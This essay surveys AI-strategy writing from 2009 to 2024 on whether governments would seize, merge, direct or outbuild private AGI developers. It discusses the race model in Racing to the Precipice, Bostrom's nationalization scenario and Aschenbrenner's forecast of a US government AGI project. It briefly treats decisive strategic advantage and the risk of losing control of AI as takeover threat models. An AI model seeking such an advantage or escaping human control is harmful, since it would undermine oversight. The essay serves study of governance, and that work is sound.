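# State Takeover of Private AGI Projects in Strategic Thinking Before 2024

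## What a state takeover of an AGI developer would mean

In writing on AI strategy, a state takeover means that a government gains decisive control over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Private companies and laboratories do most AGI development today. From about 2009, a fairly small circle of researchers asked whether governments would let these developers finish it. Their answers differed widely and affected much of their other thinking, since a plan for making AGI safe has to specify who will carry it out.

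Definitions of AGI vary a little. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. In an early paper on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) required only that programs could substitute for people in almost every field, expressly including AI research. The inclusion of AI research matters more to the question of takeover than the rest of the definition.

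### Why governments might not leave AGI to companies

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. A developer builds a system about as good at AI research as its own staff. The developer then runs many copies of it, at speeds no human team could match, and the copies design a better system, which designs its own successor. Researchers still disagree about whether this loop would accelerate or stall. As of 2026, AI companies use AI for a growing share of their coding and research, though people still do part of the work.

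Shulman and Armstrong argued that an intelligence explosion, unlike most new weapons, could upset the military balance between leading powers because it would speed up the development of everything else. A state somewhat behind in drones can still deter an attack with its older weapons, including nuclear ones. But a state only a few months behind in an intelligence explosion could find itself many generations of technology behind, and would stay there until its own explosion began. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union needed four years to follow the United States even with extensive espionage. Gaps that long would be far more than enough to produce such a lead. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states would have strong incentives to push AI research forward and to keep any system capable of an intelligence explosion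 under government control. They acknowledged that the argument depends on the speedup being large.

The usual name for the prize, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival, or in Bostrom's words, quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The holder need not be a state. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) write in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that the advantage could fall to the first superintelligent AI or to whatever entity controls it, and that entity might well be a company.

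A government could have domestic as well as foreign reasons to take over an AGI developer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that a state would need to centralize AI development just to keep its monopoly on violence. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that an accidental disaster with advanced AI would threaten all of humanity, while only a few would gain from being first, and governments commonly regulate private activity that imposes such risks on others.

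How much of this applies to a real company depends on how quickly AI capability grows. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the American atomic monopoly of 1945 might have been a decisive strategic advantage. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would hardly have crippled it. Grace added that even if the United States could have used the monopoly to dominate the world, a small group inside the project could hardly have done so. The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that a very fast and unexpected jump in capability could give a small company a decisive advantage, but thought that without one, a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated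 than to start taking everyone else's.

### Four forms of takeover

Hastings-Woodhouse describes government control over AI as a spectrum, with a single centralized project at the far end. This section distinguishes four forms of control because they put different people in charge.

Seizure means that a government takes ownership or possession of a developer, and nationalization is its usual legal form. For example, Congress could pass a law transferring the leading American laboratory's shares to the Treasury, and the laboratory's staff would become federal employees the next day.

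In a merger, a government brings several developers into one effort. For example, the White House might persuade three rival companies to move their best researchers and most of their chips to one guarded site, where they would train a single model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for an international version, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would do its largest training runs at one computing cluster, with several parties sharing the decisions.

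Under direction, the developer stays in private hands, but a government decides by law, contract or pressure what the developer may build, release or share. For example, officials might tell a listed company that it may finish its next model only if it sells the model to no foreign customer and lets government testers in first.

In a government project, the state develops AGI itself and either outpaces private developers or forbids their work. For example, an intelligence agency might hire several hundred engineers, build its own data centre and reach AGI while companies are still selling weaker products.

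| Form | Who owns the firm | Who commands the work | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | The state | Officials, or managers they appoint | Staff and officials with security clearance |
| Merger | Usually the existing shareholders, perhaps with a state stake | A joint leadership that answers to the government | Cleared staff from all the member firms |
| Direction | Private shareholders | The firm's managers, within limits that officials set | The firm, government inspectors, and any customers the rules allow |
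| Government project | Private shareholders, whose firms fall behind or stop | Officials | Cleared project staff |

The entries describe typical cases, and real arrangements would blur them. Hastings-Woodhouse gives an example based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that lets the president give government orders priority and demand information from industry. Read literally, the Act might let a president compel companies to accept government contracts and control the supply of computing equipment. Nobody outside the government's project could then train a leading model. The result would be close to nationalization, even though no shares would change hands. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the feasibility of this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Who directs the work is therefore a better test of whether a takeover has happened than who owns the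 company.

An effort that begins as a government project could also end as a merger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* predicts that a successful national project would have to absorb friendly projects and block hostile ones.

Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, describes an international research culture that values free exchange and movement. A classified project would cut its staff off from that culture, and outside critics could no longer see the work, even if the same engineers kept doing it.

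### Takeover as a variable

Any forecast of how AGI will arrive includes an assumption about who is building it. Treating takeover as a variable means changing that assumption partway through and checking whether the forecast's conclusions still hold. This check matters most for claims about a race to build AGI first, in which caution slows a developer down.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of a race between *n* teams to build AI. A state takeover would change several of the model's inputs. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster if that team comes first. Each team's enmity *e* towards the others ranges from 0, where it does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter *µ* measures how much skill counts compared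 with risk-taking.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/µ*. The team values winning in a rival's place at *se*. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by *ε/n*, because each team has a 1/*n* chance of winning. The benefit and the added risk balance at *s* = *µ/(en)*. The chance of disaster is then 1 − *µ/(en)*, or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

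Armstrong and colleagues did not model nationalization, but their model can easily include it. With *µ* = 1 and five companies with enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%. If two governments merged these companies into two projects, one under each government, and enmity stayed at 0.5, the chance would fall to zero. If enmity rose to 1 because governments distrust each other more than companies do, it would fall only to 50%. These inputs are invented and the model is crude, so the percentages mean nothing in themselves, but they show that the effect of a takeover on risk depends on the enmity between projects as well as their number.

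In the model, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. This might favour classified projects, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also hinder the trust that agreements need. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk if skill matters enough, in which case a merger would raise it.

A takeover would also change the goals of those racing to build AGI. Leung describes the leading technology firms as commercial first, with national interests secondary. A defence ministry reverses those priorities. It may care less about a product launch and far more about a foreign rival, and it can spend money for years without a customer. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two AI races already under way, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Takeovers on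 both sides would make the race among companies part of the race between the superpowers.

A wrong assumption about who will control an AGI project would do the most practical harm when giving advice. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the field, imagines a leading laboratory that comes to believe a big push would bring superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within 6 to 24 months, and asks what one should then tell laboratories, governments and the public. Suppose the laboratory's managers have promised to slow down if safety tests go badly. If officials take command in the third month, the managers who made that promise no longer make the decision. Earlier work on persuading companies would still have some value, since the staff and their habits might carry over, but it would not have reached the officials who now have the final say.

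### From 2009 to 2023

The early writing looked mainly at states. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, compared intelligent software with nuclear weapons, and the 2011 paper with Armstrong imagined an AI Manhattan Project. A reader's comment beneath the 2011 paper asked whether a corporate arms race should be considered too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) expected the US military to confiscate a successful private project. Its forum version names Google or Goldman Sachs as the loser, while the version last updated in 2016 names Google or Facebook. By then, deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was developing inside technology companies. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in January 2014, and the AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) records that the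 sale came up in the House of Lords months later, in a general debate on research spending. By 2018 Leung was arguing, in a talk quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018), that private firms were the only prominent actors with a declared ambition to build AGI. The same year, the investor Ian Hogarth wrote in *AI Nationalism* that the leading technology companies knew more about machine learning than any state. Meanwhile, national rivalry had become more prominent. In July 2017 China's government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2018 the United States created a National Security Commission on AI. In 2022 the United States imposed strict export controls, which forbid sending listed goods or knowledge abroad without a licence, to hold back its adversaries' AI; *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that it tightened them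 in 2023. Also in 2023, President Biden ordered developers to notify the government before training the very largest models and to share their safety-test results. The order lasted until January 2025.

### Three predictions

Writers before 2024 made three main predictions. Some expected the stronger forms of takeover, in which governments would seize developers, merge them or build AGI themselves. Others expected no takeover, because governments would not want one or could not carry it out. The third prediction was state direction, in which firms would stay in private hands while governments increasingly dictated what they could do.

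Writers disagreed partly about whether states would notice in time, since officials who grasp the stakes only after an intelligence explosion has begun may find nothing left to take over. They also questioned whether states would have the power and skill to take over a developer. Dafoe (2019) listed as open research questions what leverage the US government and AI companies have over each other. The writers also drew on different historical cases. Those who started from nuclear weapons had in mind the Manhattan Project, which belonged to the state from the beginning. Leung studied aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, where the state relied on firms for the technology and tried to stop them from spreading it abroad.

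## The view that governments would take over once they understood the stakes

Writers who expected a takeover mostly predicted that governments would step in once they believed AGI was near. In their view, governments had left AI research to universities and companies because hardly anyone in government believed this yet. Several versions of the prediction appeared between 2009 and 2018. The early ones focused on why a state would want control, and later ones also discussed how officials would find out in time.

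### Military advantage as the motive

The oldest version of this view came from a dispute about regulation. Some people wanted rules that would slow the development of human-level AI, while others replied that competition between jurisdictions would make such rules fail, much as efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had failed. In 2009 Shulman tried to show where the comparison with nuclear weapons was wrong. One difference he considered was that an intelligence explosion might happen too fast for people to deliberate about or supervise.

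By 2011 Shulman and Armstrong had a fuller account of what a state would gain. A lead of several technological generations might let the leading power safely disarm rivals that had nuclear weapons. They thought this was much more likely than any single generation giving a decisive advantage over the one before it. Disarming rivals this way would also take far less money and far fewer lives than it would have taken the United States to keep its nuclear monopoly after 1949. A state could therefore want control either to use such power itself or to keep it from a rival it distrusted. The second reason applies even to a government that does not want to dominate anyone.

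Shulman and Armstrong thought that states had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but that they would find it harder to enforce. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, recognizable equipment, whereas AI research needs skilled people and computers, which inspectors would have to monitor throughout a country's territory. Other states can punish a nuclear violation after the fact, but a country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand punishment. A government that could not rely on a treaty would have one more reason to keep its own AI work under close control.

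Private companies hardly appear in this argument. Shulman and Armstrong pictured a government with "in-house" systems, which amounts to a government project, and asked how far ahead of its competitors it might get. They assumed that states would take AI's potential seriously, without explaining how this would happen. They acknowledged that there was little historical evidence on whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a global catastrophe. The scientists who built the atomic bomb considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extremely improbable, so nobody had to make that choice.

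A footnote in *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, offers a small piece of evidence about military opinion. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was motivation, because people might choose not to build such systems or might use legal, financial or military means to stop others from building them. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, the consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. On this view, American AI would carry risks for the United States, but far smaller ones than Chinese AI would.

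The conversation was informal, and Chalmers does not record how many people took part. It was also about banning AI, not seizing it, and an officer who opposed a ban might have been content to leave the work with an American company. The footnote does support the narrower point that people with military training tended to judge AGI by what a foreign rival might do with it.

### Confiscation and how a project might escape it

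Brian Tomasik applied the argument to companies in December 2013, in the Center on Long-Term Risk paper that predicted confiscation by the US military. He thought powerful countries' militaries would have to be very naive to let private AI research continue indefinitely, and said the US military might already be secretly ahead by then.

Many readers would have doubted that the government could do this. Tomasik conceded that the US government as a whole was slow and incompetent with computers, but made an exception for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which was already funding a lot of public AI research. Tomasik also cited the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as proof that the government could make technical breakthroughs when it really tried. These are good examples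 of a state building something new, but they are weaker evidence for confiscation, because the government did not take a nearly finished technology from a private owner in any of them.

Tomasik listed three ways in which a private project might avoid nationalization:

- AI capability might jump so suddenly that nobody realized what was coming.
- The developers might stay underground long enough to finish, although better government surveillance would make this harder.
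- The developers might move to a safe haven, a country where no government could take them over. Tomasik suspected that other states would prevent this, as they try to suppress terrorism abroad.

Staying underground was easier to imagine in 2013 than it is now, because training a leading model now takes data centres that cost billions of dollars. A safe haven is also less likely now, because a developer would have to move its chips and power supply as well as its staff, and the host country would have to withstand pressure from Washington. A sudden jump remains the most serious of the three.

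Tomasik's conclusion was milder than the talk of confiscation suggests. He thought it "reasonably likely" that governments would ultimately control AI development or at least work closely with Google. These outcomes are very different, because a close partnership could leave Google's managers in charge of nearly everything.

A friend of Tomasik's pointed out that if governments will act once they take the idea seriously, writing about AI arms races might make them act sooner and leave less time to prepare. Tomasik thought this was a real concern but not a decisive one. He argued that popular films had already spread the basic idea of super-powerful AI, and that governments that thought about the problem decades in advance would be more likely to cooperate and less likely to panic.

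### Bostrom's path from scientific opinion to nationalization

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the most careful version of the view in 2014. Bostrom wrote that governments would likely seek to nationalize any project on their territory that they thought was close to takeoff, the point where an AI starts to improve rapidly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A powerful state might also try to acquire projects abroad through espionage, theft, bribery, threats or even conquest. A state that could not acquire a foreign project might destroy it, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent.

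At the time, intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard for promising AI projects. Bostrom presumed this was because almost everyone thought superintelligence was a long way off. If prestigious scientists came to believe there was a substantial chance of it arriving soon, he wrote, the major intelligence agencies would probably start to monitor the people and groups doing relevant research. If a project made enough progress, its government could promptly nationalize it. Political leaders who took the risk seriously enough might also regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas.

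The difficulty of monitoring would depend on its purpose. An agency could keep track of the leader by watching the few projects with the most resources, but to stop all unauthorized work it would also have to find many small groups and individuals. Bostrom thought AI research would be harder to watch than brain emulation, the attempt to copy a human brain in software, because emulation needs expensive equipment while AI research needs only a personal computer, and some of the theory only pen and paper. Even so, an agency could identify most capable researchers from their papers, conference talks, forum posts and degrees, and map their contacts. A project that was secret from the start could pass as ordinary software development. Detecting it would require highly skilled people to read its code, which an agency could do for only a few suspects.

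Rising computing costs have since made leading AGI projects much easier for an intelligence agency to detect. By 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the cost of leading computing clusters to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, leaving perhaps two or three serious players. An agency could hardly overlook a company of that size, but it might still misjudge how close the company is to AGI, because outsiders cannot tell that from the scale of its facilities.

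Bostrom did not assume that governments would get this right. Some breakthroughs are inherently hard to forecast, and officials might come to treat the subject as taboo or associate it with charlatans and hype. Industry groups might lobby to protect a profitable business, and academics might unite against colleagues who worried in public. Bostrom could not rule out a total intelligence failure, particularly if the breakthrough came early, and added that political leaders might ignore good intelligence.

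A state also needs enough time to act. Bostrom compared six strategically important technologies and estimated how long the slower superpower took to match the faster one.

| Technology | Faster superpower | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month |
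| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 months |

The gaps range from one month to five years. If a takeoff lasted only hours, days or weeks, the leading project would almost certainly finish before any other began. If it lasted many years or decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time, and perhaps none would gain an overwhelming lead.

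The intermediate case is less obvious, and Bostrom worked through an example. Suppose an AI takes a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence. For the first nine months, most of the improvement comes from its human developers and the outside world. The AI then reaches the "crossover", after which it contributes more to its own improvement than they do, and it needs only three more months. If a rival starts six months behind, the leader finishes at month 12, three months before the rival reaches its own crossover. The six-month lead is decisive, although both projects were in takeoff at the same time.

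Bostrom used the example to compare rival projects, but it also suggests roughly how long a government would have to act. If officials first became alarmed when a company's AI reached human level, they would have nine months before the crossover and a year before superintelligence. In that time they would have to confirm what was happening, settle on a policy and take charge of a laboratory whose staff they needed to cooperate. Governments have acted that fast in wartime, but they rarely do so on a technical question about which experts disagree.

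Bostrom also suggested that activists and other private individuals can do the most good where powerful states remain relatively oblivious, or where early efforts affect when and how those states get involved. They might therefore concentrate on such scenarios even if they thought states were more likely to end up in command. This advice may help to explain the field's priorities, since someone who followed it could expect nationalization and still spend a career working with private laboratories.

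### Money and secret services

Sam Altman made a related remark in 2015, before co-founding OpenAI, in two blog posts reproduced in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*. He proposed that companies working on superhuman machine intelligence periodically show regulators what their systems could do. They would not have to reveal their methods, though Altman added in parentheses that governments, once they got serious, were "likely to out-resource any private company".

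Tomasik later cited this remark as agreement that governments would probably dominate AI development in the long run, but that reads a good deal into it. Altman was making a point about resources, in a post that asked for regulation by a new agency, funding for safety research and safeguards such as computers with no outside connection. Private companies would still have done the work. Altman came closest to the idea of a takeover when he noted that there was precedent for classifying privately developed knowledge that put many lives at risk, and named SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. Classifying a company's discoveries would be a form of government direction.

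*Narrow AI Nanny*, written by Alexey Turchin in 2018, gives the most detailed treatment of the possibility that a state might build the decisive system itself. Turchin recalled that in the 2000s, people at what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization, had dismissed the idea that governments would take an interest. They thought governments were too stupid to understand what AI would be able to do, so a small private company was more likely to build such a system. Turchin considered this view clearly out of date.

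In Turchin's scenario, a state might gain a decisive advantage without AGI by combining narrow AI, which is very good at particular tasks but has no general intelligence, with its other assets. He thought the secret service of a nuclear superpower was most likely to manage this, and that the NSA and the Chinese government were the most probable places. Such a service has nearly unlimited money, large stores of data, networks of sensors and experienced researchers, and its government already has nuclear weapons. Turchin estimated that the NSA had around 40,000 employees and a budget of about $10 billion. It could also stay ahead of public knowledge by reading everything civilian researchers published while publishing nothing itself. Governments had already used this advantage in codebreaking.

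A state also has to know that it is ahead. Turchin pointed out that in 1947 the Soviet Union hinted that the atomic secret was no longer a secret, which left its real progress uncertain. A government with the world's best AI might not dare to use its advantage if it did not know what its rivals had. An intelligence service is well placed to find out, which was partly why Turchin expected the decisive project to start inside one. The winning state could then set up worldwide surveillance and ban unauthorized AGI research. Turchin called the plan dangerous and possibly immoral, and did not recommend it.

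Two of Turchin's assumptions have held up poorly. He expected narrow AI to keep advancing while AGI lagged, but companies have since made much of the progress with general-purpose models. He also expected civilian research to stay open. By 2024, according to Aschenbrenner, companies were withholding key algorithms that they would have published a couple of years earlier, so a secret service could no longer keep up just by reading published research. Turchin's evidence for secret state projects was also thin, and he more or less admits that this was unavoidable, since the most serious ones don't appear in open sources.

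### The shared argument in five premises

These writers differed about who would build the decisive system and how the state would get hold of it. Most of what they wrote nevertheless fits one argument:

1. AI systems will become able to do most AI research, and technological progress will then speed up greatly.
2. Whoever controls the leading system at that point could gain a decisive strategic advantage, or at least a very large military one.
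3. A powerful state will not willingly leave such an advantage to a foreign rival or a private company.
4. Senior officials will understand all this while they still have time to act.
5. The state will have the money, legal power and skill to take over the leading project or to outpace it.

If all five premises hold, the state ends up in control. Turchin's version is a partial exception, because it replaces the first premise with one about narrow AI. As an illustration, someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all five together about a 33% chance. A government might also take over for some other reason, such as a terrible accident, but a person who calls takeover nearly certain based on this argument has to be very confident in every premise.

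The view seems to depend most on the premise that officials will understand the stakes in time. Shulman and Armstrong assumed this, while Bostrom gave several reasons why it might be false. Tomasik's sudden jump and hidden developers are both cases where officials don't understand in time, and only the safe haven depends on the state lacking the power to act. Turchin largely avoided the problem by putting the project inside an intelligence service from the start.

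The premise that officials would notice in time is also in tension with the premise about military advantage. The faster AI improves during an intelligence explosion, the more decisive a short lead becomes, but the less time officials have to notice. If progress is slow, they have years to notice but much less reason to seize a project. The argument works best at an intermediate pace, where a lead of a few months is decisive but the warning signs begin a year or more earlier. Progress may well turn out that way, but none of these writers showed that it would.

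*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) offers a different challenge to the premise about what states will tolerate. It assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational actors that put survival first, which might lead the United States to race. It argues that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because racing would raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy. A government that reasoned this way might prefer an agreement with its rival to a crash programme. It would still need enough authority over its own companies to keep that agreement, so the objection is stronger against a government project built for speed than against government control in general.

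Mark Carrigan, in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (June 2023), found Bostrom's passage on monitoring and nationalization politically naive because it assumed that technology firms were not already closely tied to the national security infrastructure. Carrigan makes this point in one sentence, then quotes Bostrom at length without spelling out the implications.

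If firms and security agencies already work together, officials should hear about a breakthrough earlier than Bostrom feared, which makes timely understanding more likely. But the same ties seem to give a government less reason to nationalize, since it can ask for what it wants through contracts and people it already knows. Tomasik had noticed part of this in 2013, when he mentioned both DARPA's funding and a possible partnership with Google. The ties also caused friction, and Turchin cited the 2018 campaign inside Google against working with the government on military AI as one reason the United States might be losing momentum. Carrigan's objection is probably right about the starting point, and it makes a gradual increase in government influence look more likely than a sudden seizure. It does not settle how a government would behave once it believed that a contractor was about to build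 the most powerful weapon in the world.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 or 2028

The best-known later version of this view came in June 2024 from Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner presented this claim as mainly "not normative, but descriptive", but also argued at length that such a project would be necessary.

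Unlike the earlier writers, Aschenbrenner gave dates. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and people in the Pentagon and Congress to start asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The project would be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure location. An intelligence explosion would be in progress by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence would arrive by 2030.

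Much of the essay is about how officials would come to understand the stakes, which Aschenbrenner modeled on the Covid-19 pandemic. In early March 2020 New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within a few weeks the whole country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. Aschenbrenner expected the response to AI to be just as late, crude and dramatic. A frightening demonstration might set it off, such as an AI that helped novices make biological weapons or hacked critical systems on its own. So might the discovery that Chinese spies had penetrated the leading laboratories.

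The pandemic shows that a government can change course within weeks and spend enormous sums. But everyone could see the deaths and full hospitals, while an AI company's most important results may be visible only to its staff. Closing businesses and sending out money is also simpler than running a research laboratory. Aschenbrenner accepted part of this argument, writing that the government would be "incredibly late and hamfisted" and that nobody could be sure the government's project would be competent.

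The forecast does not require legal nationalization. Aschenbrenner thought the government's relationship with the laboratories might resemble the Defense Department's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Cloud computing providers, AI laboratories and the government might form a joint venture, and the laboratories would merge more or less "voluntarily", much as they had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. In the terms used earlier, this is a merger with a great deal of direction. Aschenbrenner wrote that it would still give private companies a larger role in AGI than they have ever had in weapons of mass destruction, since American companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one.

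In support, Aschenbrenner also reported that friends in San Francisco were surprised by the idea of a government project, but that most found it obvious once they had thought about it. This is weak evidence of how Washington would react, since people who build AI are more likely than officials to believe in superintelligence. Axios (2024) cautioned in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* that Aschenbrenner had roots in the effective altruism movement and was an investor in AI.

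According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how a US superintelligence project could work, people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought the idea into the mainstream. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. The recommendation was not binding, but it shows that at least some people with an official role had accepted the argument well before the dates in the forecast.

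In early December 2026 the forecast is still unresolved. The earliest date for the project, late 2026, has arrived, and the leading American laboratories are still separate private companies. At the beginning of June Ferguson wrote that the federal government had resisted attempts by individual states to regulate AI and had passed the responsibility to Congress. Washington does not seem to be in the sombre mood Aschenbrenner described, though he expected that mood to set in quickly once it began. The technical part of his timetable looks more accurate, since AI already does a growing share of the companies' coding and research. His latest date is the end of 2028, but people may still disagree then about whether he was right, because an arrangement as loose as the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing would fulfil the forecast, and a government could reach something similar by adding one contract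 or condition at a time.

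## The view that governments would not or could not take over

Other writers expected private developers to finish AGI, or at least doubted that a government would stop them. Some of their reasons concern whether a government would want to take over, since officials might not believe in AGI until late or might see no need to own something they could buy. Others concern whether it could, since events might move too fast, the state might lack the skill, staff might refuse to cooperate, or the firms might be too large and too international to seize. A government can decide to take over within a week, but it may need years to acquire the means if it lacks them.

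Most of these writers were discussing other questions, such as how quickly AI would improve or whether leaders could handle it safely, so any account of what their arguments imply about takeover is partly inference.

### Speed

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects an online exchange from late 2008 about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Robin Hanson, an economist, opened it with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can each help improve the others. The company spends millions of dollars improving them over and over. It might sell a few minor patents, but it keeps the main advances to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Officials watching such a company would see very little until it was too late to act.

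Hanson did not think the plan was realistic. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would improve one another. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing, email and linked text. The team had a huge head start on one of the century's most important technologies, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

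Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought Engelbart's tools were the wrong comparison. He focused on how quickly a competitor's output became an input to its next round of work, which he believed explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Governments barely appear in the opening exchanges. Yudkowsky did mention that an outside social force might try to cap a competitor's power, and that its success would depend on how well it could monitor the competitor and whether it could enforce its limits quickly enough to keep up.

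Hanson expected officials to have plenty of time to act but no single firm worth seizing, because the knowledge would be spread across many firms. Yudkowsky expected that officials would have little time, though there would be a single firm worth seizing.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, returned to the problem six years later. *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* (2014), by MIRI's then director Luke Muehlhauser, warned that progress might be rapid just when the hardest problems of controlling AGI first appeared. People usually succeed only after dozens or hundreds of failures, he wrote, and with AGI they might have relatively few chances before it was too late to turn back. Muehlhauser was writing about controlling the AI, but a government trying to take over a laboratory for the first time would have the same difficulty.

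AI has developed much more visibly than UberTool would have, because leading developers sell their models to the public, but the final progress to AGI could still be fast. A developer whose AI did nearly all of its research could make months of progress between two official briefings, particularly if it kept its best system for internal use. The speed argument therefore becomes stronger as AGI approaches, unless officials already have staff and legal powers in place.

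### Disbelief

In 2013 Muehlhauser's *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* set out a hopeful argument that "elites", meaning the leaders of governments and companies, would cope with AI without special help. The argument's basic structure came from Carl Shulman, although neither he nor Muehlhauser fully endorsed it. According to this argument, visible signals would probably come before human-level AI, because new ideas often take years of tweaking and performance in fields such as vision and speech mostly improves smoothly. Leaders who saw the signals would probably act, as they had against the risk of asteroid impacts.

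Muehlhauser was not much comforted, because he put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10% and believed that leaders often failed to act even with plenty of warning. His 2014 essay gives the example of organ donation, which countries can greatly increase by making people opt out instead of opting in. When someone at a meeting of prominent people proposed that countries copy such practices from one another, everyone agreed that it was a good idea and that it would never happen.

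The hopeful argument concerns safety measures, but a takeover also requires officials to notice the signals and act on them. Muehlhauser's collection of opinions, *Elites and AI* (2013), shows how far people disagreed about this:

- The cryptographer Wei Dai expected that any last-minute scramble by mainstream leaders to slow AI down would probably come too late.
- Paul Christiano thought it would become fairly clear, perhaps years in advance, that broadly human-level AI was coming, and that governments would grow more concerned as it did.
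- Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was optimistic because powerful people tend to be relatively rational and information about AI's dangers was spreading.

In the forum discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk paper, a reader suggested that Tomasik's list of ways to escape nationalization should include governments overlooking AGI. The reader wrote that most governments were still getting used to the internet and that probably nobody in them had the job of noticing dangerous AI. The reader also thought this inattention was worth encouraging.

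Officials who consulted experts at the time would have had little reason to hurry, and those facing an election could reasonably have left the matter to their successors. In a survey cited by Muehlhauser, the median estimate among the most-cited living AI scientists was a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050.

In a 2024 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's forecast, one participant suggested that the first AI able to do research might give governments their first convincing warning just as takeover became useless. If enough chips and know-how had already spread, shutting down the leading developer might gain a government only a year. But if an AI that could do many ordinary jobs came well before one that could do research, governments might have several years to take control of large amounts of computing power. Another participant could not imagine officials standing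 aside once they had seen human-level systems, since officials could quietly go to the laboratory and propose working together.

So far, AI seems to be following the slower sequence, taking on ordinary work before it can do research without people. In 2013, officials' disbelief about AI was a strong reason to expect governments not to act. That reason is much weaker now, especially since governments began to pay close attention to AI in 2023. Officials can still accept that AI matters while doubting that an intelligence explosion is near. That doubt could be enough to delay a takeover, but not to delay government contracts or new rules.

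### Skill

Many people thought governments could not build AGI because companies had the talent and computing power and paid better. Leung reports that in 2017 corporate laboratories published twice as large a share of AI papers as government-funded laboratories did, and that Amazon spent $16.1 billion on research and development and Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $13.9 billion. The US government's 2019 budget put $5.3 billion into autonomous and unmanned systems at the agencies Leung counted.

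These numbers somewhat exaggerate the gap, because the company figures cover all their research, while the government figure covers a single field at a few agencies. Federal spending on all research was well over $100 billion a year, so the government had the money but spent it on other things. Universities also remained important. Seven of the ten largest contributors to a leading AI conference in 2017 were universities, although Google contributed the most papers. It is harder to dispute Leung's broader judgement that the American state paid for much of the early research but never built an AI workforce comparable to those of firms and universities.

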